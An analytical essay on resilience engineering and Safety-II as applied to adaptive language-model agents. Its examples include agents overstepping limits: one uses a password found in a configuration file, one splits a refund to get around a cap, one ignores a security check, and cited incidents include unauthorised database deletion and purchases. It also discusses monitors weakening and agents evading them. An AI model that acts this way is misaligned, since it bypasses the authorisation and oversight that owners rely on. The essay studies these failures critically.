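# Resilience Engineering, Safety-II and Adaptive Language-Model Agents

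## What resilience means and what an adaptive agent does

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how complex systems cope with events nobody planned for. Its founders studied aircraft, hospitals and nuclear control rooms, and came to think that such systems stay safe largely because the people in them keep adjusting their work to conditions the designers did not foresee. Software now makes similar adjustments. A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. When a step fails, it often tries something else. It is an open question whether this makes a system more resilient or only makes its behavior harder to bound and predict.

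Suppose a company has an agent that compiles a sales report every night, and one night its query to the sales database times out. The agent finds the same figures in two other places. One is a read-only copy of the database, which the company keeps for this purpose. The other is the live accounting server, which the agent can reach only with an administrator's password that somebody left in a configuration file. Either route gets the report out by morning, and both involve the same step of switching from a failed source to one that has the data. But the agent is authorized to use only the copy, and it can't learn that from the timeout message.

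### The loop, and where adaptation enters it

An agent starts from a goal stated in words by a person or another program. The model reads the goal and a description of the available tools, then produces an action, usually a request to run one tool with particular inputs. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software around it, called the harness, checks the request against any limits the developers have set and runs the tool. The harness then adds the result, which may be data or an error, to the text that the model reads next. The model produces its next action based on everything so far, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an agent's reliability depends on this whole loop, since a changed tool interface or an overbroad permission can undermine an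 otherwise capable model.

An agent adapts when it gets a result that its plan did not allow for. The smallest response is a retry, which sends the same request again in case the fault was temporary. If the agent suspects that its request was wrong, it may change it, for example by shortening the date range or correcting a column name. It may also make a new plan to get the figures another way, or roll back, undoing earlier steps so that it does not send out half a report. These are all forms of self-correction, in which the agent detects and repairs its own error or a failed step. When self-correction is not enough, the agent can escalate, which means stopping and handing the problem to a person or another authority.

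An outsider can foresee some of these moves much more easily than others. Developers often write the retry into the harness as a fixed rule, such as halting after three attempts, so anyone who reads the rule knows what will happen. A new plan is harder to foresee because the model composes it during the task from whatever the tools and permissions allow.

Pan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. An agent that retries without bound or escalates too late has failed in its operating loop, because its rules for checking and stopping did not work. An agent that acts outside its authorization has failed in its conduct, even if the loop ran smoothly. The reporting agent with the borrowed password may not have failed in its loop at all, since it noticed the fault, switched source once and finished on time.

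### Where resilience engineering came from

The field grew out of the study of people at work in dangerous places. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, existing safety theories could not explain how the operators had become so confused about what was happening inside the plant. The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods responded by treating operators and their machines as one joint system. They and others went on to study aviation, critical care medicine and space mission control in the same way.

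In October 2004 the Swedish civil aviation authority and the nuclear power inspectorate sponsored a meeting of fourteen researchers in Söderköping, Sweden (Evans 2006). Hollnagel, Woods and the engineer Nancy Leveson edited the book that followed, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006). Its central claim is that failure results from the adaptations people need to cope with a complex world, not from a breakdown or malfunction. Because time and resources are finite, these adaptations are always approximate, and some turn out badly.

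In *Resilience Engineering*, an overview on his website, Hollnagel recalls that the 2006 volume described resilience as an organisation's ability to "maintain or regain a dynamically stable state" after a major mishap or under continuous stress. Under his later, broader definition, a system is resilient if it can adjust its functioning before, during or after changes, disturbances and opportunities, and so sustain required operations under expected and unexpected conditions.

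Under that wording, the reporting agent counts as resilient even when it borrows the password, because it adjusts its functioning during a disturbance and sustains the required operation. A defender of the wording can reply that "required" covers the rules of access as well as the report. That is a fair reply in a cockpit or an operating theatre, where professionals already know such rules and work by them. Anyone applying the wording to an agent has to find out how much of that background the agent has.

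Hollnagel also named the two outlooks on safety that recur in the later debate. In Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. Its practitioners look for the causes of accidents and remove them or put barriers in the way. In Safety-II, safety means the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. Its practitioners study ordinary successful work because they believe that successes and failures both come from everyday adjustments, or performance variability. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from the European air traffic organisation, recommends combining the two outlooks.

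### Four meanings of resilience

By the middle of the last decade the word had spread so far that people were using it for quite different things. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorted the uses into four:

- Rebound is the return to equilibrium after a shock.
- Robustness is the capacity to absorb disturbances, in practice those within a range that the designers had in mind.
- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise challenges the system's limits. Its opposite is brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance at those limits.
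- Sustained adaptability belongs to a whole network of people, organisations and machines, and means that the network keeps its ability to adapt to surprises still to come.

The reporting agent shows how much these can differ. If the database goes down for ten minutes and the agent waits, retries and delivers its report a little late, that is rebound. If the developers foresaw outages and connected the read-only copy in advance, so that the outage causes no delay, that is robustness, which protects only against the problems they foresaw. If the supplier retires the database's interface over a weekend, both the original and the copy become unavailable, and an agent with excellent rebound will keep retrying a service that has been permanently shut down.

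An agent with some graceful extensibility would do better. It might build a reduced report from last week's export, mark it as provisional and ask somebody in finance for a new source. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes this kind of stretching as invoking new resources, responses, relationships and priorities. By that description, asking for help is part of graceful extensibility rather than a failure of it.

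Sustained adaptability can still fail. If the agent patches the report together from exports every week and nobody knows, the company comes to depend on those exports without realizing it. The employee who could once compile the figures by hand forgets how, or leaves. Each report looks like a success, but the company becomes less able to handle the next surprise.

An agent that recovers from an error is therefore not necessarily resilient. Woods, in *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*, his chapter in the 2006 volume, points out that all systems adapt. He reserves "resilience" for how well a system handles disruptions that fall outside its existing mechanisms for adapting. A retry rule is one of those mechanisms. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) adds that adaptive capacity, the potential to act differently when conditions change, has to exist before the disruption arrives, and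 that it includes recognising when the existing plan is still good enough. By this standard, an agent that discards its plan at every error message varies its behaviour a lot but has little adaptive capacity.

### Reliability is something else again

Pan and colleagues define the reliability of an AI system as dependable performance of its intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, with clear evidence. A claim of reliability therefore covers a declared set of conditions, whereas resilience in Woods's preferred sense concerns what happens when events fall outside that set. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that resilience engineering often concerns unexpected disturbances, including those too improbable for a conventional risk assessment to count as credible. A reporting agent could run without a fault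 for a thousand nights and then fail when the interface disappears, while another could adapt well to that change but still get the totals wrong on one ordinary night in twenty.

Woods lists robustness as one meaning of resilience, while Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat it as a component of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. Their measure of robustness to faults is the agent's success rate when its tools malfunction divided by its success rate when they work, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks under normal conditions and 60 under faults scores 0.75. They expect a robust agent to handle tool errors through retries or fallbacks, so self-correction raises this score.

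One might expect self-correction to make an agent less consistent. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of repeated runs that succeed on each task, *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent scores 0 on a task if it succeeds in half its runs, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so a high score does not imply competence. They also compare the sequence of actions from run to run, because an agent is harder to audit when that sequence changes.

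But they make these comparisons under identical conditions. An agent therefore scores lower on consistency if it varies its route when nothing has changed, but not if it changes its route only when something has gone wrong. The score doesn't measure whether anyone could have predicted the route an agent takes around a fault, which is the issue with the borrowed password.

None of this amounts to safety, either. The agent with the password, for example, would pass a fault test that counted only finished reports. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, since unsafe behavior can emerge from tools, memory and control loops even when the model is well aligned. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide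 rare catastrophes.

### Why the question is new

The founding literature assigned adaptation to people rather than machines. EUROCONTROL's white paper describes technological systems as designed to have little or no performance variability, so they work reliably only in a highly stable environment and people have to absorb the remaining variation. In 2018, Woods called catching surprises "a fundamentally human capability", however much technology assists it. He argued that organisations succeed because responsible people adapt to make the system work despite its design.

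A language-model agent fits neither half of this picture. It is software, but its performance varies a great deal, and it can do some of what the theory assigned to people, such as noticing that a plan has stopped working and finding another. But Woods wrote of *responsible* people, and the theory draws on cases of practitioners who knew their trade and would have to answer for the result. Similar behavior alone does not justify extending the conclusion to agents. Direct comparisons are also scarce. When *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) appeared, no consistent benchmark yet compared language models with humans on the ability to sustain a group's welfare through disruptions.

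One answer extends Safety-II to software. It treats self-correction as adaptive capacity and the agent's variability as what gets work done when conditions change, so it predicts that tight limits will prevent rescues as well as trespasses. The competing answer comes from system safety engineering, which aims to keep a system out of hazardous states by enforcing constraints on its behavior. On this view, a component that invents its own routes makes it harder to establish what the system can do, and its freedom has to stay within limits that it cannot change. Leveson is the best-known advocate of this tradition and a sharp critic of Safety-II, despite having co-edited the 2006 volume. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) reports not recognizing Hollnagel's Safety-I from 40 years of safety engineering practice, and therefore sees Safety-II as resting on a contrast with something engineers do not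 do.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can show which distinctions matter and where adaptation is expected to reach its limits, but not how often events occur. A theory based on observations of people also needs new evidence before anyone applies it to software.

Controlled experiments can provide some of that support. In fault injection, researchers deliberately cause a failure, such as a timeout, and compare the agent's behavior with and without it to isolate the fault's effect. But because the researchers anticipated the fault, a good result is stronger evidence of robustness than of graceful extensibility. A test environment may also lack things an agent could find in a real system, such as a forgotten password.

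In field studies, researchers observe real work, including successes that nobody writes up, but many things change at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused an outcome. Surveys cover more workplaces but record what people believe about their systems.

Incident reports are the most vivid evidence, but also the easiest to over-read. Rabanser and colleagues cite two well-known cases in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Such cases show that agents cross limits in real use, but not how often, because hardly anyone records how many tasks agents complete without trouble. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives to classify causes, not to compute rates. Woods and Hollnagel had already complained in the *Prologue* to the 2006 volume that hindsight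 dominates safety work. For agents, the record is skewed in both directions, because it omits failures that were quietly averted and violations that still produced the result the user wanted.

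## Theory: Hollnagel's case that variability makes things go right

Hollnagel's case for Safety-II starts from a similar complaint, that organizations investigate accidents at length but hardly look at the ordinary days when the same people did much the same work without trouble. In the EUROCONTROL white paper, Hollnagel and his co-authors build on this to argue that anyone who makes work safer by restricting how people vary it will also prevent much of what makes it succeed.

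### The argument, premise by premise

Success is far more common than failure. If, for illustration, one operation in 10,000 goes wrong, a safety manager who studies only that failure ignores the 9,999 that go right. Commercial aviation had a much lower failure rate in 2012, with 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights, or one in every 500,000. In the 2015 health-care version of the EUROCONTROL paper, Hollnagel, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite put the rate for hospital patients at a few percent, and as high as 10 percent on some counts. Success is still the usual outcome at 10 percent, but a ward with that rate also has many failures to learn from.

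The next premise is that nobody can fully understand a modern workplace by studying its parts separately. Engineers build an aircraft from components and can often explain a breakdown by finding the faulty one, but Hollnagel and his co-authors deny that this method works for organizations or the tasks people do in them. They call a system intractable when people only partly know how it works, describing it takes many details, and it changes before anyone can finish the description. Nobody can write complete instructions for such a system, so the people in it have to fill the gaps as they go.

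The white paper also rejects the idea that human performance has only two states, working and failed. It accepts this picture for technological components. A fuse, for example, either conducts or has blown. People's performance gets better and worse but hardly ever stops altogether. A tired nurse who gives the right drug twenty minutes late has neither functioned as specified nor broken down.

Safety-II rests on the last premise, the belief that success and failure come from the same approximate adjustments. In heavy traffic, an air traffic controller might shorten a routine radio exchange and save a minute one day, then do the same another day and be misheard by a pilot. The white paper therefore concludes that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work".

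That conclusion goes further than the premises. Even if good and bad outcomes both come from adjustments, some kinds of adjustment may fail much more often than others, and an organization could forbid only those. To find out, investigators would have to know whether a given deviation is more common in systems that had accidents than in systems that did not. *Variability* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2019), a critical paper led from Delft University of Technology, calls this the denominator problem and reports that such data are very hard to get. The white paper doesn't include any. The count of 9,999 good outcomes also doesn't show how many needed an adjustment, since good equipment design would have produced some of them anyway.

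The white paper recommends combining Safety-I and Safety-II, which is a milder position than its argument suggests. It acknowledges that most adverse events are simple enough for Safety-I methods, and says Safety-II is needed for the growing number of cases where those methods fail.

### Why work departs from the plan

Much of the variability comes from what Hollnagel calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People have limited time and effort, so the more they spend preparing for a task, the less they have left for doing it. An agent diagnosing a fault faces the same trade-off when it can read all 40,000 lines of a log or only the last 200. Reading the last 200 is usually enough and leaves more time for the repair, but the same shortcut produces a wrong diagnosis if the first error is on line 3,000. Developers set part of this balance by limiting time, cost and number of steps, so an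 agent that checks too little may do so because those limits are too tight.

The trade-off is one reason work-as-done (what people actually do) differs from work-as-imagined (what managers and designers think people do). Hollnagel's (2017) slides on health care give the example of emergency surgery on a broken hip, to which about 75 clinical guidelines and policies apply. No surgical team can consult 75 documents while the patient waits. Even Ale and colleagues, who distrust Safety-II, concede that work stops when workers in an industrial dispute follow every regulation to the letter.

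For an agent, work-as-imagined consists of its instructions, tool descriptions and permissions, and work-as-done is in the record of its tool calls. This makes work-as-done easier to study in agents than in people. Hollnagel mostly has to interview people, with questions such as what they do when information is missing, whereas a company can read every command its agent ran. The record shows less reliably why the agent ran them.

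Ale and colleagues argue that when people must break rules to keep a system going, somebody should decide whether to change the design, change the rules or enforce them. An organization skips this decision if it tolerates the gap between its rules and actual practice because the work is getting done.

### The four potentials

Hollnagel thinks resilience takes more than adjustment on the spot. In the 2017 slides he lists four potentials that an organization needs: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. His questions about responding include which events the organization has a response ready for and what threshold triggers it. He asks how many of its monitoring indicators give advance warning and how long people take to interpret them. He also asks whether the organization learns from successes as well as failures, and how far ahead it looks when anticipating. In one hospital example, staff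 assess whether they follow defined thresholds, actions and stopping rules as patient numbers rise.

The nightly reporting agent is uneven across the four potentials. It responds quickly, but it monitors only what its tools return, and only while it is running. It learns nothing from one night to the next unless the harness saves notes for it, and nothing prompts it to look beyond tomorrow's report. Self-correction is mostly a form of responding, so the company has to supply monitoring, learning and anticipation. It may well be able to, because Hollnagel applies the potentials at every scale, from a clinical team to a whole health-care organization. But a company that sees the agent recover every night may not notice that nobody is doing the other three.

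### The functional resonance analysis method

Hollnagel developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to study how adjustments interact. He first published its principles in 2004, and the United Nations agency for civil aviation has since issued guidance on it (ICAO, 2024). An analyst using FRAM begins with how an activity normally goes well, even when investigating an accident.

*The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) divides an analysis into four steps. The analyst describes the functions that the activity needs, works out how the output of each one can vary, looks for ways these variations could combine, and recommends how to dampen or encourage them. A function, which has up to six aspects, is something that has to happen, such as "to diagnose a patient", whoever or whatever does it.

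Take an agent that maintains the website of an online shop. It reads a ticket describing a problem, fetches the logs, edits a configuration file, tests the change and deploys it. The aspects of the editing step might look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | "To edit the configuration" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | The agent's summary of the ticket |
| Output | The result | A changed configuration file |
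| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | A saved copy of the old file exists |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while running | The logs |
| Control | What supervises or regulates it | Company rules on which settings the agent may change |
| Time | Constraints on when or how long | The fix must be live before the evening |

Everything in the table except the output has to be the output of some other function, so the analyst has to find the dependencies, which Hollnagel calls couplings. The summary comes from reading the ticket, and the logs come from fetching them. The company rules come from a background function, which the analyst assumes will stay constant during the activity, though the rules may still be bad.

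Outputs vary in timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and in precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). The next function can use an acceptable output but has to adjust for it.

Now suppose the shop has five regional servers sharing one database, which accepts 500 connections at once. Each server may open up to 80, so together they can use at most 400. One morning the Frankfurt server reaches its limit and customers there start getting errors. The right fix is to double Frankfurt's limit to 160, which brings the possible total to 480.

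Suppose first that the agent's summary of the ticket is imprecise and mentions checkout errors and a connection limit but not Frankfurt. If the logs arrive on time, they show errors from Frankfurt alone, and the agent changes the right server. Or suppose the summary names Frankfurt, but the log service is an hour behind, so the logs stop before the errors began. The agent has less evidence but still changes the right server. In both cases the possible total is 480 and nobody notices anything.

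If both things happen on the same morning, the agent has no sign that the problem is regional. It doubles the default limit for all five servers, which raises the possible total to 800. The change passes its test because the test environment contains only one server, and the agent deploys it. During the evening rush, the servers together request more than 500 connections. The database rejects the excess, and checkout fails in every region.

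Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, in which ordinary variations in several functions, each too small to matter alone, reinforce one another until the effect is large. An investigator looking for a root cause could pick the vague summary, the late logs or the unrealistic test, but all three had probably been present on many mornings when nothing went wrong. A FRAM analyst might recommend that the ticket form require a region, or that the agent check the age of the logs before editing. The company could also cap total connections across all servers, which is probably where an engineer of Leveson's school would start. The cap would work even if nobody had foreseen this combination.

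FRAM can show that such a combination is possible, but not how probable it is. Hollnagel acknowledges that there is no generally accepted way to quantify variability, and Ale and colleagues point out that a quantitative answer would need a simulation of the process on top of the FRAM model. Simulation is easier with an agent than with a surgical team, since a developer can run the same five steps a thousand times with late logs.

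A harder problem is that FRAM sorts functions by what performs them. By default it treats technology as stable, people as varying often and widely, and organizations as varying slowly but widely. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, had to override the default for technology when they modelled a coding agent inside an AI company. They describe the agent's output as varying as much as a person's, but at machine speed and without the social accountability or awareness of the situation that limit human variability.

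Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns in which safeguards weaken even though no component fails. In one, the human reviewer receives the agent's code with the agent's explanation, and ends up confirming the explanation instead of examining the code. In another, staff gradually grant more exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that never fire. Because the same pressures act on every safeguard, checks meant to back each other up weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so by their own account they modelled work-as-imagined, and they have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice. They also note that analysts using FRAM assume everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. FRAM would therefore be the wrong method for an agent that was deliberately evading its monitors.

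### Do varying paths absorb a varying world?

The most direct attempt to apply this kind of thinking to agents is *Agency is the New Resilience*, an undated essay by GitHub Next, a research group at the software company GitHub. The essay accepts that nobody can know in advance which steps an agent will take, but denies that this makes agents random. It argues that an agent chooses each step by observing its surroundings and pursuing a goal, so its path varies with the surroundings but still heads toward the goal.

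Its example is an agent asked for the exact date of its user's graduation. The agent can't access the university's records, so it tries old emails, then calendar entries, then graduation photographs. Any of these might lead it to the same date.

The example may suit the argument too well. It has one correct answer, and looking through one's own photographs changes nothing, but an agent that edits, pays or deletes can reach its goal and still cause damage along the way. There is also some evidence against the claim about destinations. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), each step off the standard route to a solution made the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too, so at least some detours lead further away.

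GitHub Next names three ways in which agents work around problems. In modified resubmission, a service rejects a request because its interface has changed, and the agent uses the error message to rewrite the request. This helps if a field has been renamed, but it is harmful if the service rejected the request because it broke a rule. For example, an agent might ask for a $5,000 refund, learn that the limit is $1,000, and send five smaller requests instead. A corrected request can also go through for the wrong amount, without any error, if the new interface expects cents rather than dollars.

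Resource rediscovery happens when an agent doesn't find a file or web page where it expected to and searches until it does. This works well when somebody has moved the file, but people also remove things on purpose. If the sales department has withdrawn a price list because it contained a mistake, an agent that retrieves an archived copy brings the mistake back. The password that the reporting agent found in the configuration file, on the night things went wrong, was also a rediscovered resource.

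In error reclassification, an agent receives an error that contains the information it needed and treats the step as a success. This is sometimes sensible, as when a program prints the right answer and then crashes while closing. It goes wrong when the error itself is the important information. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested what agents do when a service that protects them fails, such as a tool that verifies digital signatures. Agents often carried on without the protection, and they still completed the task in 78% of the cases where a fault had lowered security. In 68 runs, they went ahead even though the verification tool was working and had correctly reported a problem. A company that counted completed tasks would have recorded most of these security failures as successes.

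All three patterns depend on the agent correctly judging whether an obstacle is an accident or a decision. Agents have trouble with much simpler judgments. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), they recovered best on tasks that offered alternative tools, and did steadily worse as the faults went from obvious to deceptive. GitHub Next includes the important proviso that agents should act "within the boundaries and guardrails that we've set". If the guardrails block every harmful route, it matters little which of the remaining routes the agent takes, but the essay doesn't explain how to build such guardrails. It advises developers to write informative error messages, give resources clear identifiers and report partial successes. It would also help if developers indicated whether a refusal is deliberate.

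### What the theory takes for granted about people

Hollnagel's optimism about adjustment depends on assumptions about the people who do it. *Right Flight*, Darby's (2014) review of Hollnagel's book on the two kinds of safety, quotes four abilities that Safety-II credits to people. They can find and overcome design flaws, recognize what a situation really demands, interpret procedures to suit the conditions, and catch a problem before it gets seriously worse. A capable agent can do some of each. Hollnagel also assumes other qualities that he rarely needs to spell out, because experienced pilots and nurses already bring them to work.

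Human workers share the purpose behind their instructions. A finance clerk knows that the sales report exists so that managers can make decisions on Monday, and that no manager would want anyone to break into the accounting server to get it. A language-model agent has only a sentence asking for a report. Its developers can write the purpose down, and a modern language model will probably make good use of it, but they have to think of doing so.

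Experienced staff also know what their actions lead to in their particular workplace. Hollnagel explains that approximate adjustments rarely do harm because people "mostly know what to expect" and can compensate. A language model may contain more general information about databases than any clerk has learned, yet have no access to the fact that five servers in this workplace share one database. Colleagues also get used to each other, and Hollnagel writes that in a stable workplace their adjustments come to match over time. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent's behavior changes overnight when a company upgrades the model, while the monitoring around it is still tuned to the old one. Such a change has no close parallel among people.

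Agents also differ from human workers in accountability. FRAM counts the expectations of managers and co-workers, and a worker's own sense of what others expect, as forms of control. An agent can follow a written statement of those expectations, but it cannot lose a license or have to face a patient's family, and the people who answer for the result may not have seen the decision. Accountable people often cut corners, though, so this difference should not be overstated. Ale and colleagues observe that people ignore rules for small, immediate gains, and they regard humans as the most variable component of any system.

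Ale and colleagues' deeper objection to Safety-II, which applies to people and software alike, is that it assumes future variations will stay within bounds from which the system can recover. They cite the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife. People routinely coped with each of the conditions involved, which were flights diverted to a small airfield, crews of very unequal experience, controllers with limited English and take-offs in poor visibility, but together these led to a disaster. Hollnagel could describe the accident in almost the same way, as a case of functional resonance, but they disagree about the remedy. Hollnagel would study how such coping usually succeeds and manage it, while Ale and colleagues want to reduce variability as far as possible, because learning by trial and error requires the error to happen first and some errors are fatal.

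The 2019 paper predicts that artificial intelligence will sharpen this conflict. Systems that adjust to the results of their own actions are more variable than conventional software, and so less predictable. Safety-II therefore seems to suit them better, but it also leaves more uncertainty about what state the system will end up in. And if engineers believe that somebody will cope with surprises, they have less reason to prevent those surprises. The paper offers no measurements and predates today's agents, but its warning about engineers easily extends to them, since engineers may now expect the agent to do the coping.

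In a follow-up, Ale and colleagues call for combining Safety-I with Safety-II. They would build the defenses into the design and count on human ingenuity only as an additional layer. In the online shop, that would mean setting the cap on database connections before relying on the agent to notice that its logs were an hour old.

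## Theory: Woods on how adaptive systems stretch and run out

Ale and colleagues worry that variation will exceed the bounds from which a system can recover. Woods assumes it eventually will. In his 2018 theory of graceful extensibility, he tries to explain why some systems stretch when this happens while others collapse.

The theory rests on two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change never stops. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), a post about the theory on the blog Surfing Complexity, admits that both sound banal but calls it remarkable how often designers ignore them. Both hold for the nightly reporting agent. Its harness limits the number of steps it can take, and other people keep changing the databases it queries, so one night it will face a change that it can't handle within that limit.

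### The ten proto-theorems

Woods derives ten "proto-theorems" from these assumptions. They are closer to argued generalizations than to proven theorems. They concern the "unit of adaptive behavior", which is anything that adjusts what it does as conditions change. A unit can be a cell, a nurse or a hospital. An agent also qualifies, and so does the team that runs it.

Three of the proto-theorems are about managing saturation. Every unit can adapt only within a limited range, which Woods calls its capacity for maneuver. Responding to one event uses up some of that capacity, leaving less for the next. Because events near or beyond the limit will keep occurring, every unit risks saturation, the point at which it has no capacity left to respond to further demands. It therefore needs some way to extend its range before it reaches that point. In his 2016 overview, Woods defines the risk of saturation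 by comparing the remaining capacity with what current and upcoming demands require. An agent with ten steps left may therefore have enough or far too few, depending on how much of the task remains.

Another three are about networks. No unit has enough range to manage the risk of saturation alone. Its neighbors can extend or constrict its capacity. As they pursue their own goals, they also change the pressures on it, so it has to look for a new balance among its own goals.

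The host of the podcast Oddly Influenced gives a good example of this in *Resilience engineering with Lorin Hochstein*, an episode with a former Netflix engineer. A truck full of cattle overturned on a highway near the veterinary school where the host's wife worked. The school's staff did triage at the roadside, which they had to do only once in some thirty years, and called local farmers, who brought their own cattle trailers. The police were there, but by his wife's account they mostly stood around.

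Woods calls what the farmers did reciprocity. One unit gives up some of its limited resources to help another, and trusts that the other will do the same when the roles are reversed. Helping leaves the donor with less for its own work, so a unit that has to meet only its own performance standards has good reason to refuse.

This part of the theory probably matters most for agents. A developer can give an agent more steps, more tools and a better model, but if Woods is right, the agent will still meet events it can't handle without help. An agent that never escalates is brittle by this standard, however high its success rate. Agents also can't reciprocate quite as the farmers could, because they have no stake in whether anyone helps them next time, so the people who deploy them have to decide in advance who will provide help and what kind.

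Woods groups the last four proto-theorems under the heading of outmaneuvering constraints. A unit performs differently near saturation than far from it, so it needs a base capacity for ordinary variation and an extended capacity for surprises. The two compete for the same resources. If a company cuts an agent's step limit to what a typical task needs, it saves money every night but leaves the agent no spare steps on an unusual night. Woods thinks this happens to growing systems generally, with better average performance but a larger share of big collapses.

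The other three concern what a unit can know. Every unit is local, and no position in the network gives a complete view. Any single viewpoint reveals some things and hides others, though people can overcome this by comparing several. A unit's understanding of its own or its neighbors' capacity is usually wrong unless somebody keeps correcting it.

Surfing Complexity's *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* highlights a passage in which Woods requires that, over the long run, a unit at any scale have a means to "adjust how it adapts". A retry is an adaptation, and changing the retry rule after a month of outages adjusts how the agent adapts. On a strict reading, the agent itself would have to make that change, but an agent that can rewrite its own limits is much harder to bound than one that can't. A company could instead leave such changes to its developers and treat them and the agent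 as one unit, which would then adjust only as fast as the developers notice the need.

### What an agent has in reserve

For a language-model agent, capacity for maneuver probably consists mostly of five things.

| Reserve | How it runs down | How someone could extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Context, the text the model can read at once | Error messages and failed attempts fill it up | The harness summarizes or removes old results |
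| Step budget | Every action takes a step, including each retry | The harness allows more steps |
| Time | Waiting and retrying bring the deadline closer | The user accepts a late or partial result |
| Permissions | Permitted routes fail until none is left | A system's owner grants temporary access |
| Access to help | Staff become busy or go home | Another person or agent takes over part of the task |

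One failed query uses up several of these at once, taking a step, several minutes and perhaps a few hundred lines of context. They also can't be added into a single total, because an agent with 40 steps left and no permitted source of data can't do anything useful with those steps. Developers can't simply enlarge all of them either. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) borrows from organization science and treats the scaling of agents as a balance between resource constraints and gains in performance.

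Permissions are a special case because a new permission also gives an agent new ways to do damage, whereas more time mostly lets it do more of what it was already doing. The reporting agent that used the administrator's password extended its capacity for maneuver, which looks a lot like graceful extensibility by Woods's description of stretching. But the farmers in the cattle truck case agreed to bring their trailers, while nobody in accounting agreed to what the agent did.

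Woods could call the move a failure if the query slowed the accounting server and reduced that department's own capacity. If it did no such harm, he would have less reason to object under his theory. Woods warns that initiative can "run too wide" without direction, so that units work against one another. But too much pressure to follow rules reduces initiative, and he leaves resilience engineering to specify an architecture that balances the two, which is also the hard part of setting an agent's permissions.

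### Decompensation

*Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (Woods and Branlat, 2011) describes three patterns of breakdown, using examples from urban firefighting and crisis management. In one, decompensation, a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. Until then, its compensation hides how bad the situation has become.

A fire commander who has sent every crew into a building has nobody left when the fire spreads next door. Extra crews called only once the need is certain will arrive too late. Experienced commanders therefore try to keep some crews in reserve and ask for help early. In the Oddly Influenced interview, Hochstein gives the software example of a service that automatically adds computers as its traffic grows, up to a maximum number. Beyond that limit, it may turn some requests away and serve the rest, or it may stop serving anyone.

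An agent's retries can hide trouble in the same way. Suppose an agent looks up 1,000 invoices a night in a supplier's system that is slowly becoming less reliable. It gets up to 8 independent attempts at each invoice. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the agent finds a given invoice with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. Dividing this probability by *p* gives the average number of attempts per invoice. The numbers below are invented.

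| Success per attempt | Task success | Mean attempts | Invoices left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 100% | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 94% | 3.1 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 5.7 | 430 |

The agent misses 4 more invoices when success per attempt falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and another 426 when it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A manager who watches only task success would see almost no change during the first decline, even though the agent's effort has nearly doubled. An alarm that goes off at an average of 1.5 attempts would warn the manager while the agent was still finding nearly every invoice. This is an example of Woods's "fluency law", the principle that well-adapted work looks easy and so hides the difficulties it has overcome.

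The employee who handles the leftovers also has limits. Someone who can trace 20 missing invoices in a morning can handle 4 but not 58, so help may run out just when it is most needed. The retries may also make things worse. At 0.1 the agent sends about 5,700 requests a night, up from 1,100, and if heavy traffic is slowing the supplier's system, the extra requests add to that traffic.

Keeping a reserve, as the fire commanders do, would give the employee more work. Suppose the agent hands an invoice over after six failures, so that it still has the steps and context to explain what it tried. With a 0.5 chance of success on each try, it would find 98.4% of the invoices instead of 99.6%, and the employee would get about 16 a night instead of 4. The extra work would come every night, but the company would benefit from the reserve only on bad nights.

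The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the supplier's system is completely down, all eight attempts fail and task success visibly drops at once. Retries therefore hide intermittent faults much better than total ones. An agent that tries a different search each time probably makes its attempts more independent than a fixed retry rule would, so it should complete more tasks but also hide a deterioration for longer.

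In experiments, agents with similar success rates can need very different amounts of effort to recover from disturbances. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten agent systems on 400 household tasks in a simulator. It measured recovery cost, the extra planning, movement and risk between a disturbance and the return to acceptable execution, relative to the work that remained. Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded on 56.3% and 55.8% of tasks, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. Among successful runs, physical disturbances raised recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3, an increase that success rates alone would not show.

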